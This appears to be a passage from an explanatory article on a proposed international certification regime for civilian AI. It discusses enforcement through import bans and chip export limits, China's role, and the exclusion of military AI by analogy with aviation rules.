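Countries would have reason to seek the certificate because certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major countries could start it and draw in others through trade.

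The restriction on chips looks easier to enforce because advanced chips are physical goods made in a few factories, although smugglers can move them and chips already abroad will keep working. The ban on imports would be much harder to police. A customs officer can check an aircraft part's papers and serial number, but cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped design a washing machine or write its software. Importers would have to sign declarations, and somebody would have to investigate the false ones.

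The plan also depends heavily on China, which makes many of the strongest open models and a large share of the world's manufactured goods. If China stayed out, a strict import ban would disrupt trade so badly that few governments would apply it. If China joined at the start, it and the United States would have to agree on the shared standard, which might be weak as a result.

The proposal excludes AI systems that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, on the expectation that they will need different rules. Aviation has the same exception, since the Chicago Convention does not apply to military aircraft. But a fighter jet is hard to use as an airliner, whereas a government could train a model for its army and later give it to a company.
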